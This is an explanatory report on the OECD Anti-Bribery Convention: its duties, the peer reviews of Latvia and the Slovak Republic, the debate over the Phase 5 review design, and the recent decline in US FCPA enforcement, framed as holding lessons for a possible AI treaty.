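# The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention: peer review, uneven home-state enforcement and lessons for an AI treaty

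## What the 1997 Convention requires of its parties

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires its parties to make bribing foreign officials to win business a crime. Its full name is the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions. Governments negotiated it in 1997 at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy market economies, and it took effect in February 1999. Forty-six states are now parties.

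The Convention covers foreign bribery, which means offering, promising or giving an undue advantage to an official of another state to win or keep international business. It deals only with the supply side (those who pay bribes and their home states). A company's home state is where it is incorporated or has its seat, rather than where it acts. The treaty does not cover the demand side (the officials who take bribes and the states that employ them). Enforcement therefore falls to governments that have to investigate conduct in other countries, often by companies that employ many voters at home.

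Nearly all the parties have passed the necessary laws, but by the OECD's count, sixteen had not reported a single sanction for foreign bribery by the end of 2024. A treaty that required states to police what AI developers based in their territory do abroad would depend on the same kind of duty.

### From an American law to a treaty

In the mid-1970s, investigators tracing the money behind Watergate found that large companies kept secret funds for paying politicians at home and abroad. More than 400 companies admitted to questionable payments, and they had paid well over $300 million to foreign officials, politicians and parties. Lockheed, the aircraft maker, had bought influence in Japan, Italy and the Netherlands. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), which made it a crime for American firms to bribe foreign officials and required companies listed on American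 exchanges to keep accurate books.

For the next two decades no other large exporter had a comparable law. A French or German company that bribed a foreign official to win a contract over an American bidder broke no law at home, and could often deduct the bribe from its taxable profits. American exporters complained, and in 1988 Congress narrowed the FCPA somewhat. It also urged the president to negotiate an agreement within the OECD, whose members were home to most of the competing companies, to hold those companies to a similar standard.

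The other governments were in no hurry to act, since a state that moved early would have put its exporters at the same disadvantage as American ones. In 1994 the OECD Council, where member governments take decisions, adopted a non-binding recommendation that members take steps against foreign bribery. It did not commit them to making such bribery a crime. The members also set up the OECD Working Group on Bribery that year to monitor the results. A recommendation against the tax deduction of bribes followed in April 1996.

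By then governments were arguing about what form their commitment should take. The United States feared that treaty talks would drag on for years and wanted governments to change their criminal law at once. France and Germany wanted a binding treaty so that no country would have to act before its rivals. A revised recommendation of May 1997 was a compromise in which governments agreed on the common elements of an offence and on a short deadline for a treaty containing it. The negotiators adopted the text on 21 November 1997, and ministers signed it in Paris on 17 December.

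The fear of going first also shaped the rule on entry into force. The Convention would take effect only once five of the OECD's ten largest exporters, listed in Article 15, had ratified it, and those five had to account for at least 60 percent of the ten's combined exports. No five could reach 60 percent without both the United States and Germany. The rule therefore kept a few small exporters from being bound before their larger competitors unless they chose to be. If the condition was still unmet at the end of 1998, states that had ratified could bring the treaty into force among themselves, provided at least two declared themselves ready. By mid-December 1998 the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had ratified. Together they accounted for just over 60 percent of the ten's exports, but a fifth ratification was still needed. Canada ratified on 17 December, and the Convention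 took effect sixty days later, on 15 February 1999. The United States also had to change its law, and in 1998 Congress amended the FCPA to cover, among others, foreigners who further a bribe while on American soil.

### The duties

The *Phase 4 Monitoring Guide* (OECD, 2023), the handbook for the current round of country reviews, reprints the Convention with the official Commentaries that the negotiators adopted on the same day. The Commentaries are short numbered notes on what the articles mean, and they contain much of the treaty's practical content.

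Commentary 2 sets out the principle of functional equivalence, which governs how the rest of the Convention is read. Parties may meet a duty by different legal means if the effect is the same, and they need not change the fundamental principles of their legal systems. Under Commentary 3, for example, one state may pass a statute specifically about foreign officials while another relies on a general statute against bribing agents of any kind. Both comply, provided that prosecutors need not prove anything beyond the elements in the treaty. A state may even define the offence as inducing an official to breach a duty, as long as its courts do not require proof of what the law of the official's own country required. The principle made it possible for common-law and civil-law countries to sign the same text, but it also means that a reviewer can rarely tell whether a party complies from its statute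 alone.

Article 1 requires each party to make it a crime for any person to intentionally offer, promise or give an undue advantage to a foreign public official so that the official will act, or refrain from acting, in an official capacity. The purpose must be to obtain or keep business, or some other improper advantage, in international business. An offer is a crime even if the official rejects it. The advantage need not be money, and it may go to a third party such as a relative. The offence covers bribes made directly or through an intermediary. Authorising or aiding a bribe is also an offence.

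The term "official" covers legislators, judges, administrators, staff of international organisations and people who perform a public function for a state enterprise. A state enterprise is one over which a government has a dominant influence, but its staff are not officials if it operates on a normal commercial basis, without subsidies or privileges (Commentaries 14 and 15).

Under the Commentaries, it is no defence that the company was the best qualified bidder, that the sum was small, that local custom tolerates such payments or that it could not have won the business otherwise. The offence does not cover payments that the written law of the official's country permits or requires. It also excludes small "facilitation" payments, made to get officials to do what they should do anyway, such as issuing a permit. The negotiators called these payments corrosive but doubted that criminal law in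 other countries was a practical response.

**Companies (Article 2).** Each party must, "in accordance with its legal principles", establish the liability of legal persons, meaning companies and other entities that the law can hold liable in their own right. A state whose law does not recognise corporate crime need not introduce it (Commentary 20). The article also leaves national law to decide whether the conduct of the board, any manager or every employee counts as the company's. Since most foreign bribery takes place inside large organisations, that decision affects how many cases a prosecutor can bring.

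**Sanctions (Article 3).** Penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and comparable to those for bribing the party's own officials. Individuals must face prison terms long enough to permit extradition. If a party's law does not hold companies criminally liable, they must face non-criminal sanctions of equal seriousness, including fines. The state must be able to confiscate the bribe and the profits it brought, or impose a monetary penalty of comparable effect. Parties only have to consider exclusion from public contracts.

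**Jurisdiction (Article 4).** A party must be able to prosecute when any part of the offence takes place on its territory. Under Commentary 25, this rule should be read broadly, so that no extensive physical connection to the bribe is necessary. A state that already prosecutes its nationals for crimes committed abroad must do so for foreign bribery, on the same principles, but other states are not obliged to start. Each party must still review whether its jurisdiction is effective against foreign bribery and take remedial steps if it is not. When several parties have jurisdiction over the same bribe, they must consult if one of them asks.

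Article 5, on enforcement, later caused the most trouble. It leaves investigation and prosecution to each party's own rules, but investigators and prosecutors may not let the "national economic interest" sway them, nor the harm a case might do to relations with another country, nor who the suspected person or company is. These are a government's most likely reasons for leaving a large exporter alone. But Commentary 27 recognises national systems of prosecutorial discretion as fundamental and provides only that prosecutors should exercise it on professional grounds, free of improper political influence. A prosecutor may therefore drop a case because the evidence is weak, but dropping it because the company is about to sign an arms contract is a breach. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of reason lay behind a decision, as later disputes in the United Kingdom and Canada showed.

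Under Article 6, limitation periods must leave adequate time to investigate and prosecute. Under Article 7, a state that treats the bribery of its own officials as grounds for a money-laundering charge must treat foreign bribery the same way.

Article 8, on accounting, requires parties to prohibit off-the-books accounts, invented expenses, mislabelled liabilities and false documents when companies use them to bribe foreign officials or hide the bribery. Commentary 29 explains why this is useful. The bribe may be paid in a distant country, but the false entry is usually in the company's records at home, where an investigator can get at it.

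**Co-operation (Articles 9 and 10).** Parties must give one another prompt legal assistance, such as bank records and witness statements, to the fullest extent their laws allow. This duty covers criminal cases and also non-criminal proceedings against companies, which matters for states that do not hold companies criminally liable. The Convention bars parties from citing bank secrecy to refuse help in criminal matters, but not in non-criminal ones. Many states assist only when the conduct is a crime in both countries, and the Convention treats that condition as met for any offence within its scope. Foreign bribery is also an extraditable offence between the parties. A state that refuses to extradite a suspect solely because the person is its national must submit the case to its own prosecutors.

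**Monitoring (Article 12).** The parties must take part in "a programme of systematic follow-up", in which they review one another in successive rounds through the Working Group on Bribery. A state under review cannot veto the report on itself, a rule known as consensus minus one. The treaty creates no court and provides for no fine or trade penalty against a party that does nothing to implement it. Under Article 17, any party may leave on a year's notice.

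### One bribe, followed through the articles

A hypothetical case helps show where these duties apply and where they stop. A maker of railway signals based in state A, which is a party, owns a subsidiary incorporated in state B, which is not. The subsidiary bids for an €80 million contract with B's heavily subsidised state railway and hires a local agent on a €4 million commission. The agent passes €1 million of it to the railway official who scores the bids. The subsidiary wins the contract, records the commission as market research and pays its profits to the parent company as dividends.

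Suppose first that a sales director at headquarters in A had approved the payment by email, knowing what it was for. Article 1 then applies in full, because the recipient is a foreign official from A's point of view, the agent is an intermediary, and the director authorised the bribe. The email gives A a territorial link, which should be enough on the broad reading in Commentary 25, although all the money moved outside A. Article 2 requires A to have some way of holding the parent liable, but A's law determines whether this director is senior enough to trigger that liability. If the parent also records the payment as "market research" in its own accounts to hide the bribe, Article 8 supplies a second charge that is easier to prove. Under Article 3, the director faces prison, and A can fine the company and confiscate the profits on the contract.

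The agent's bank account is in state C. If C is a party, it must help A and cannot refuse on grounds of bank secrecy in a criminal case. B is not a party, so the Convention does not require it to help, and A has to rely on whatever other treaties the two have. If B were a party, it would have to assist A, but Article 1 would not require it to prosecute anyone, because the official is B's own. B's transport minister then tells A's ambassador that the next contract may go elsewhere. Article 5 requires A's prosecutors to disregard this warning.

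Without the email, A could close the file and still comply with the 1997 text. In this version, headquarters set an ambitious sales target, asked no questions about a 5 percent commission, and received the dividends. The subsidiary's manager and the agent are both citizens of B and never left it. The territorial duty does not apply because no part of the offence took place in A, and no national of A paid or authorised anything. Article 2 does not make a parent company liable for a subsidiary merely because it owns it. Article 8 does not help much either if the parent consolidated the subsidiary's figures in good faith, since it covers false entries that a company makes in order to bribe or to conceal a bribe.

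If the subsidiary's manager were instead a citizen of A on secondment, A would have to be able to prosecute the manager, but only if it prosecutes its nationals for other crimes committed abroad. Many states do so only if the act was also illegal where it took place. That condition would be met here as long as B outlaws the bribery of its own officials, even under a quite different statute (Commentary 26).

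A company that works through many layers of subsidiaries and agents, and whose head office avoids learning what they do, can considerably reduce its exposure to the bribery offence in Article 1. Each state can decide how far its own law reaches such companies. Some states go well beyond what the treaty requires, but others are not obliged to.

### What the 2021 Recommendation added

The parties have never amended the Convention. An amendment takes effect only once every party has ratified it, unless the parties agree otherwise by consensus. They have instead built on the Convention through recommendations of the OECD Council. The most recent, of 26 November 2021, replaced a 2009 version. A recommendation is not legally binding, but it has some force because the Working Group reviews the parties against both it and the treaty.

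Its first annex addresses the second version of the railway case. A party may make a company liable for the acts of people at various levels of authority. If it instead requires the involvement of top management, it should at least cover cases in which a top manager failed to prevent a subordinate's bribe, including through poor supervision or inadequate controls. A state should be able to hold a company liable without convicting any individual, and whether or not it has jurisdiction over the person who paid the bribe. A company should not escape liability by merging, by restructuring, or by using intermediaries, including "related legal persons", to pay a bribe on its behalf.

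State A would now have to look harder at whether the subsidiary bribed on the parent's behalf or for itself, and whether the head office failed to supervise it by not asking questions. The annex makes these proper questions for a prosecutor, but it does not say that ownership alone settles them.

*Key Takeaways from the OECD 2021 Recommendation on Foreign Bribery* (Low and Bennett 2022), written by lawyers at the firm Steptoe, identifies several subjects that were new to the OECD or newly prominent. Low had commented on a draft of the Recommendation at the Working Group's invitation. The Recommendation was the first time the OECD addressed the demand side of bribery, though it did so gently. It asks governments to train their diplomats to help firms facing requests for bribes, and to publish the rules on what their own officials may accept. It also calls for stronger protection of whistleblowers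 and for data-protection rules that do not unduly impede investigations. Small facilitation payments remain outside the offence, but the Recommendation asks governments to review their approach to them periodically and to encourage companies to prohibit or discourage them.

The Recommendation also addresses the established practice of settling foreign bribery cases without a full trial. Many cases now end in such a non-trial resolution. One form is the deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charges while the company meets agreed conditions. The OECD encourages governments to consider non-trial resolutions, as long as they set clear criteria, publish the main facts and the penalty where appropriate, and provide for oversight. The overseer need not be a judge, which Low and Bennett consider significant. States pursuing the same scheme should co-ordinate early and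 pay attention to the risk of prosecuting a company twice for the same conduct. Low and Bennett expected little of this to change American practice and thought the effect elsewhere would depend on whether governments acted on it.

### Who is bound

According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page, the 46 parties are the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru, Romania, Russia and South Africa. Any state that joins the OECD must also join the Convention. A state outside the OECD can join the Convention if it first becomes a full member of the Working Group, whose existing members decide on admission by consensus.

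In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the OECD Council suspended it from the Working Group except for monitoring under Article 12. Russia remains a party to the Convention, with all of a party's duties, and the other parties may still review it.

Ukraine is about to become the 47th party. It joined the Working Group in December 2025, and its parliament then had to bring national law into line. The accession law was to take effect only together with amendments to the criminal code, Ukrainian News reported. TI Ukraine's *Parliament backs bill to join OECD anti-bribery convention* (2026) reports that the bill passed its first vote on 26 May 2026 and proposed criminal liability for legal entities, which is one way of meeting Article 2. Foreign minister Andrii Sybiha completed the legal procedure in early December and called it a milestone on the way to OECD membership, according to *Ukraine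 joins OECD anti-bribery pact* (Mukhina, 2026). Ukraine deposited its instrument of accession in Paris on 8 December, 24 Канал reported in *Украина стала 47-м участником Конвенции ОЭСР о борьбе со взяточничеством* (2026), and the Convention will bind it from 6 February 2027.

Indonesia, Thailand and Mauritius formally asked to accede in 2025, but none had acceded by the time Ukraine became the 47th party. Indonesia is the furthest of the three from meeting the most basic duty, which is to make foreign bribery a crime. It still has no explicit offence of foreign bribery. Antara News' *Indonesia moves to criminalize foreign bribery for OECD membership* (2026) describes a revision of the anti-corruption law that was under government review in October. The government wants to join the OECD by 2028.

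According to OECD figures, the group, including Ukraine, accounts for more than two-thirds of world exports and almost 90 percent of outgoing foreign direct investment. China is the largest exporter outside the group.

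## How a review works, followed through Latvia and the Slovak Republic

The parties hold one another to the Convention mainly by publishing the results of their reviews. In June 2026 the Working Group completed its latest reviews of Latvia and the Slovak Republic, two small members of the European Union, following the same procedure for each. It commended Latvia, which had sanctioned two companies for foreign bribery and put two more on trial. It told the Slovak Republic to deal urgently with "serious deficiencies", including some in the foreign bribery offence itself.

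### Phases 1 to 4

The reviews come in rounds called phases, which each party goes through in order. In Phase 1, reviewers read the law itself to check whether it covers everything in Article 1, whether companies can be liable and whether the penalties are high enough. In Phase 2, they examine whether police, prosecutors and courts are able to use the law and whether they do use it. In 2009 the Working Group made the reviews permanent and decided that the rounds after Phase 2 should be shorter and more focused. Phase 3, the first of these, concentrated on enforcement and on what a party had done about earlier recommendations.

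Phase 4 began in 2016. According to the OECD's *Phase 4 Monitoring Guide*, each review covers problems common to the whole group, progress on the party's known weaknesses, enforcement, and changes to the party's laws or institutions. Reviewers are supposed to fit the review to the country and leave out minor matters that caused no trouble before.

Latvia joined the Convention in May 2014 and has been through all four phases. In Phase 2 the Working Group praised Latvia's legislation but was particularly concerned about its capacity to enforce criminal law and about the laundering of corrupt money from abroad, according to *OECD: Performance lags behind planning on bribery*, by the Latvian public broadcaster LSM. By Phase 3, in October 2019, Latvia had made money laundering easier to prove and was prosecuting more cases. The OECD's *Reforms in Latvia must result in stronger enforcement to tackle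 foreign bribery* (2019) left open whether this would lead to more foreign bribery cases.

Two years later, KNAB, the Latvian anti-corruption bureau that investigates foreign bribery, counted 35 of Latvia's 44 Phase 3 recommendations as fully or partly carried out. According to the OECD's summary of that follow-up, the Working Group still found it "highly concerning" that Latvia had not held any financial institution criminally liable for money laundering.

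The Slovak Republic waited much longer between reviews. The Working Group adopted its Phase 3 report in June 2012 and the conclusions on its follow-up in November 2014. The next full review ended in June 2026, fourteen years after the last. According to the guide, Phase 4 was expected to take five to seven years to cover all parties, but the Working Group was still adopting Phase 4 reports ten years after the round began. The Slovak government undid a good deal between its two reviews.

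### Questionnaires and lead examiners

A Phase 4 review starts with written questions. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, sends the country a standard questionnaire that every party answers and a supplementary one about its own circumstances. It also writes to the other members of the Working Group to ask how well the country has co-operated with them on cases.

The questions cover individual cases in some detail, including who allegedly paid whom, what position each person held, what the charges were and how the case ended. The guide justifies the request for names by citing Article 5, since reviewers can hardly tell whether a suspect's identity influenced a prosecutor if they do not know who the suspect was. If secrecy or data-protection laws prevent a country from handing over such details, it can discuss alternatives, such as giving them only orally during the visit.

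Two other parties act as lead examiners. Where possible, one should have a legal system similar to the reviewed country's, and one should have taken part in its Phase 3 review. Each normally appoints two experts, at least one of whom should be a law enforcement official with experience of corruption cases. The experts work with Secretariat staff and should remain available for the follow-up two years later. Every party serves as lead examiner for two others during a round. The examining party pays its experts' travel costs, while the reviewed country pays for answering the questions and hosting the visit.

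Czech and Mexican officials led the 2021 follow-up on Latvia, and Latvia in turn sent a diplomat from its OECD delegation and a prosecutor to examine Slovenia's progress. The OECD's *Slovenia Phase 4 follow up report* (2023) is fairly blunt, even though a state that expects to be examined itself might be tempted to go easy on others. Slovenia had taken no steps to review the three- and six-month time limits on special investigative measures in foreign bribery cases, and it had not yet issued guidance on plea agreements.

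### The visit

The examiners then spend two to four days in the country, where they meet officials, judges, members of parliament and people from outside government in a series of panels. They compare the answers, which can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss. For example, the ministry of justice may describe close co-operation with the tax authority when the tax inspectors have never heard of foreign bribery.

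The government must produce every official the examiners ask to see. It must also do its best to bring in the outsiders they want, and take reasonable steps to provide at least one senior political figure. It need not disclose anything its own law protects. Officials are encouraged to discuss real cases in confidence, including ones that failed, and the published report leaves out confidential information about those cases.

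The examiners visited Latvia in late January 2026. They met the responsible ministries, KNAB, prosecutors and the courts, as well as people from finance, business, non-governmental organisations and the media, according to the Latvian Ministry of Justice's *OECD Working Group on Bribery experts visit Latvia*. A partner at the law firm Sorainen represented the Latvian bar at one meeting, according to Sorainen's *OECD Working Group on Bribery Phase 4 Evaluation of Latvia* (2026).

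Government representatives may sit in on the panels with outsiders but should not intervene. Even if they stay silent, witnesses may not feel safe. A lawyer whose clients depend on government contracts, for example, may well say less with an official in the room. At a 2026 consultation on the future of the reviews, participants warned that people who report enforcement failures face a real risk of retaliation in some countries, according to *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (Bonucci and Maia Daniel, 2026). Nicola Bonucci, a former OECD director for legal affairs, and Juliana Maia Daniel, a lawyer in São Paulo, both took part in the consultation.

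### Three readings

After the visit, the Secretariat writes a preliminary report that incorporates the lead examiners' views and draft recommendations. The country under review can comment on the report and propose corrections. If the lead examiners disagree with each other or with the Secretariat, the disagreement must appear in the draft, and the full Working Group resolves it. All members receive the draft at least three weeks before they meet.

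The examiners and the country's delegation first hold preparatory meetings to clear up factual errors and as many disputes as they can. The Working Group then takes the report through three readings:

- At the first reading, members debate the substance of the draft and the lead examiners' comments.
- At the second, they consider the recommendations, the summary, the press release and any remaining disagreements. They also decide whether the country should face additional measures.
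- At the third, they adopt the report and the press release.

Between readings, the two sides meet separately to revise the text. According to the OECD (2026), the meeting that adopted the Latvian report ran from 23 to 26 June, so this stage takes about four days.

The Working Group makes all these decisions by consensus minus one, so the reviewed state cannot block them, but it has a right to have its views fully reflected in the report. Under ordinary consensus, the Slovak government could have blocked any text that called its law seriously deficient.

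The rule removes only the reviewed state's veto, so an ally of that state could in principle still hold out for milder wording. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens or how far a published report differs from the draft.

The OECD publishes the report as soon as possible after the third reading. It released both the Latvian and the Slovak reports on 7 July (Boguslawski, 2026, *OECD group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do*). The reviewed government then has two months from the meeting to translate at least the summary, the recommendations and the press release and put them on an official website. Translation matters because a hundred-page report in English is easy to ignore in Bratislava. The Slovak news agency TASR covered the criticism the day after publication in *OECD Report Lists Slovakia's Deficiencies in Combating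 Foreign Bribery*.

### Why the results differed

The table below sets out the main findings and recommendations as the OECD announced them for Latvia and the Slovak Republic.

| | Latvia | Slovak Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Overall finding | "Substantial progress" | "Serious deficiencies" |
| Cases against companies | Two sanctioned, two on trial | None mentioned; the new corporate liability law is untested in foreign bribery |
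| The offence | Stronger than before, but courts should not read it too narrowly | Key elements need clarifying, as does the relationship with other corruption offences |
| Proceeds of bribery | Confiscate them as far as possible | Issue guidelines and train officials to trace, value and seize them |
| Detection | Adopt a strategy and encourage companies to report | Notify prosecutors immediately of every report of possible foreign bribery |
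| Whistleblowers | Apply the existing protections effectively | Remove exemptions, so that all whistleblowers can qualify |
| Next reports | June 2028 | June 2027 on seven high-priority recommendations; June 2028 on all |

The Working Group told both governments that their bribery offence might not cover everything it should, that they needed to do better at recovering the proceeds and that their protection of whistleblowers had gaps. In Latvia, it worried that people could escape liability by "feeding" officials, which presumably means giving them a stream of benefits without tying any of them to a particular favour. It also asked Latvia to give its justice system enough resources.

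Latvia had foreign bribery cases, and the Slovak Republic apparently did not. According to KNAB, courts have issued final rulings in two criminal proceedings and imposed "coercive measures" on the companies. Latvian law uses these measures for companies in place of ordinary criminal punishment, the kind of difference that functional equivalence allows. Two more proceedings over bribes allegedly paid in the interests of Latvian companies are before the courts. Four proceedings in twelve years of membership is a modest total, but more than many parties have. Latvia had also strengthened the offence, raised the fines for companies and overhauled its controls on money laundering.

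The Working Group was as worried about recent changes in the Slovak Republic as about the state of its law. It found that reorganisations and amendments had made foreign bribery harder to investigate and prosecute. It also objected to an attempt to dismantle the Whistleblower Protection Office, whose work it praised.

The OECD's announcement does not identify the reorganisations and amendments, but other sources suggest what they were. The European Commission (2024) reported that the Slovak parliament dissolved the Special Prosecutor's Office and passed a criminal law reform under a fast-track procedure. The government's bill lowered the penalties for economic crimes and for crimes by public officials, according to the Slovak National Centre for Human Rights' *The fulfillment of recommendation given by international and regional institutions*. Lower penalties for other offences can still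 affect foreign bribery cases, because prosecutors often rely on related charges.

The Working Group credited the Slovak Republic for its new corporate liability law and for adding specialised prosecutors. But a country can have reasonable laws and still get a bad report if its institutions are getting weaker and it has no foreign bribery cases.

### What follows a bad report

Every reviewed country has to report back in writing within 24 months, whatever the result. The Secretariat sends a reminder after about a year. The country must respond to each recommendation and explain any inaction. The Working Group then grades each recommendation as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented, and publishes its conclusions with the country's report. A government that later changes its law can ask for a new grade on a recommendation, normally no more than once every two years.

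A country that neglects recommendations on core matters must provide additional reports by fixed dates. The Slovak Republic already has to give one, the oral report due in June 2027.

If the country is still not carrying out the Convention properly after that, the Working Group should consider a repeat review, which it calls Phase 4bis. The repeat follows the same procedure but concentrates on the worst problems, and may include a second, simpler visit, ideally by the same examiners. The Working Group can also consider a repeat if poor attendance at the first visit kept the examiners from reaching a judgement. It had already repeated the first phase for the Slovak Republic, which produced the OECD's *Review of Implementation of the Convention and 1997 Recommendation Phase 1bis Report*.

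For continued failure, paragraph 78 of the guide lists eleven further measures:

- **Expedited reporting.** The country reports on its progress as often as every meeting of the Working Group.
- **Monitoring sub-group.** A few members follow the country's progress, meet its officials and recommend next steps.
- **Letter from the chair.** The chair of the Working Group writes to the responsible ministers.
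- **Diplomatic engagement.** The country's ambassador or another diplomat comes to a meeting to discuss the problem.
- **Action plan.** The country drafts a plan to fix specific deficiencies, and the Working Group can ask for a better one.
- **Technical mission.** A delegation visits to discuss possible solutions.
- **High-level mission.** The chair, the head of the OECD's anti-corruption division and several heads of delegation meet ministers and senior officials.
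- **Public statement.** The Working Group publicly expresses concern and asks the country to comply quickly.
- **Due diligence warning.** The Working Group announces that the country's failures may justify closer checks on companies based there. It must first warn the country in confidence.
- **High-priority recommendation.** An important or long-neglected recommendation goes on a public list until the country implements it or events make it obsolete.
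- **Suspension from the next phase.** The Working Group publicly holds the country back in its current phase, where monitoring continues. It reconsiders the suspension at least every two years.

The Working Group can use these measures in any order and can invent others. None of the eleven is a fine or a trade sanction. Most make a government's failure more visible or take up more of its officials' time. Even a suspended country loses little besides its reputation, because it remains under review.

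Of these measures, only the due diligence warning could cost money. A bank or prospective partner that took it seriously would ask more questions of every company from that country, including those that had never paid a bribe. Exporters would have a reason to complain to their government. The effect depends on whether banks and buyers act on the warning, which the Convention does not require.

### Whether the pressure works

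The guide describes the reviews as a process of "mutual evaluation and peer pressure". The theory is that officials dislike explaining failures to foreign counterparts they meet regularly, and that a public report gives journalists and opposition politicians evidence for criticizing the government at home.

The two countries' records give this some support. *Slovak Republic must urgently introduce effective legislation holding companies liable* (2012) states the OECD's main demand in its title, and the country has since passed such a law. In Latvia, the Working Group kept asking for enforcement after the legislation had improved, and enforcement eventually came.

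It is much harder to show that the reviews caused these changes. Latvia joined the Convention while seeking OECD membership, which it gained in 2016, so its early reforms had another motive. Its later work on money laundering is also hard to attribute to the Working Group alone. The guide lists several other organisations with overlapping aims, including the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and Moneyval, a Council of Europe body that reviews countries' controls. Every party to the Convention undergoes review, so there are no unreviewed parties to use as a comparison.

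The Slovak case also suggests that it is easier to get a country to pass a law than to use it. Fourteen years after the demand for corporate liability, the law passed in response has not been tested in a foreign bribery case. The prospect of review also did not stop parliament from dissolving the Special Prosecutor's Office. When parliament did so, more than nine years had passed since the Working Group's conclusions on the last Slovak follow-up, and the Group did not adopt a new report for another two. By that point, its examiners could only describe the damage and ask for it to be repaired.

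Peer pressure probably works best on a government that already wants to improve, or at least to be seen improving, and has officials who can use a foreign report to win an argument at home. Latvia seems to fit. It is less clear what the reviews can do about a government that has decided to weaken its own prosecutors. The June 2027 report will be an early test.

### Self-reported data and the design of Phase 5

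Bonucci and Maia Daniel criticise the reviews for relying heavily on governments' self-reported enforcement statistics. These are least reliable when a government is failing to enforce the law or is reporting selectively. Unlike prosecutions, tips that nobody followed up usually leave no record, and a decline in enforcement appears in the statistics only after a delay.

The procedure has some protection against this. The Secretariat does its own research, other parties describe their dealings with the country, and the panels bring in outsiders. But these checks mostly happen around a visit that may come only once in a decade, and they work better for known allegations than for bribes that nobody noticed. Latvia has sanctioned two companies, but that reveals little about how many Latvian companies have paid bribes abroad, which is one reason a strategy for detecting such bribes would be useful.

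The Working Group is now designing Phase 5. It collected written submissions between 22 April and 25 May 2026 and met business representatives, defence lawyers, academics and civil society groups in Paris in June. Money is short, and several parties complained of fatigue from overlapping reviews by different international bodies. Bonucci and Maia Daniel therefore favoured cheap changes over new institutions.

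To address the data problem, they propose that outsiders contribute throughout the cycle. Organisations such as Transparency International, the International Bar Association and academic networks would each name a contact point to send the Secretariat information on cases and enforcement problems. They would do this at set times, for instance before each Working Group meeting, and in a common format that allows comparison between countries. The contact points could also shield people who are afraid to speak in front of their own government. The Working Group would still make the assessment. Lawyers have an interest in being consulted more often, but the proposal would address a real weakness. It would have given Slovak lawyers and campaigners a regular channel for raising the closure of the Special Prosecutor's Office long before the 2026 review.

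Bonucci and Maia Daniel also want the intensity of a review to depend on what a party is doing now. There is broad support for tailoring reviews further, but they oppose giving a party a lighter review because of its strong record. They argue that an established enforcer can retreat quickly, as the United States recently has, and that a light review would then reduce scrutiny just when the country needed more.

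Since most parties have adequate statutes, Bonucci and Maia Daniel would have Phase 5 spend less time on legal texts and more on results. Reviewers would look at how long investigations take, how good they are, how much of the profit from bribery the state recovers, and whether co-operation with other countries produces anything. Each party would also set out its enforcement objectives for the next cycle, and the following review could check whether it had met them. Bonucci and Maia Daniel concede that promises are easy to make and hard to test, and they want the objectives only to supplement the examination of what a party has done.

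Other suggestions concerned officials who solicit bribes and the lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents who help hide bribes, all of whom get little attention in the reviews. Participants at the June meeting also complained that information about the Working Group was hard to find, and asked for enforcement data broken down by year. Short comparisons of countries met with more caution, because readers tend to treat them as league tables, which governments resist and can learn to game. Reports that compare how several countries handle one problem seemed a safer way to get much of the same benefit.

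The design was still open in August 2026, when Bonucci and Maia Daniel wrote that they expected the Working Group to settle it in the coming months. No decision appears to have become public by early December.

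## The United States as main enforcer and its retreat in 2025

Bonucci and Maia Daniel warned that an established enforcer can retreat quickly, and gave the United States as their example. From the mid-2000s, US authorities brought more than twenty foreign bribery cases a year against companies, and about a third of those companies were foreign. In February 2025 President Donald Trump told prosecutors to stop opening new cases while the government rewrote its enforcement policy, arguing that the FCPA was making American companies lose business. The pause lasted four months. Prosecutors have since brought far fewer cases than before, mostly against individuals.

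### How an American law reaches foreign companies

The FCPA bans bribery by "issuers", by "domestic concerns" and by anyone who acts on American soil. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026), a law firm's annual survey, explains these terms. An issuer is a company, American or foreign, that has securities on an American exchange or must file reports with the stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A European manufacturer, for example, becomes an issuer if its American Depositary Receipts, certificates representing its shares, trade in New York. A domestic concern is any American citizen, national or resident, or any business that is organised under the law of a US state or has its main place of business in the country.

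Most corporate cases depend on the company having a US listing. *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) examined all 337 bribery-related actions against companies from 1977 to 2017. Three quarters were against issuers, a fifth against firms that had acted on US territory, and 5 percent against domestic concerns. In the paper's sample of 6,488 multinationals based in states party to the Convention, 1.6 percent faced an FCPA action between 2005 and 2017. A foreign company with a US listing was at least as likely to face one as a comparable American company.

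The FCPA's accounting rules also require issuers to maintain internal controls that can prevent and detect violations. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, and the SEC brings civil ones against issuers. In civil accounting cases, the SEC need not prove intent or connect the false entry to a bribe. This could change the outcome of the railway case in which headquarters asked no questions about a 5 percent commission. If the parent's shares traded in New York, the SEC could treat the failure to ask as a failure of internal controls, even if nobody at headquarters knew about the bribe.

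The case of Asante Berko, a banker with American and Ghanaian citizenship, shows how little of a scheme has to happen in the United States for US prosecutors to bring a case. They accused Berko of bribing Ghanaian officials so that a Turkish client could build a power plant. Berko's lawyers objected that almost everything had taken place abroad, and that the American connections were Berko's citizenship, payments through correspondent banks, one transfer to a US account and one email sent from the country. A jury convicted Berko in August 2026.

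The FCPA does not cover foreign officials who take bribes. Prosecutors have long charged them with money laundering instead, and in December 2023 Congress made it a crime for a foreign official to accept a bribe. The new law goes beyond the Convention, but two years later nobody had been charged under it.

### From two cases a year to more than twenty

The United States rarely enforced the FCPA in its first two decades. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, documents how the executive branch deliberately under-enforced it while the government pressed for a treaty. The table below shows enforcement after that period. The first two rows count only companies, while the others also include individuals, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

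| Period | Actions | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–2004 | 53 | 2 | Christensen and colleagues |
| 2005–2017 | 284 | 22 | Christensen and colleagues |
| 2013–2016 | 126 | 32 | Gibson Dunn |
| 2017–2020 | 164 | 41 | Gibson Dunn |
| 2021–2024 | 96 | 24 | Gibson Dunn |
| 2025 | 8 | 8 | Gibson Dunn |

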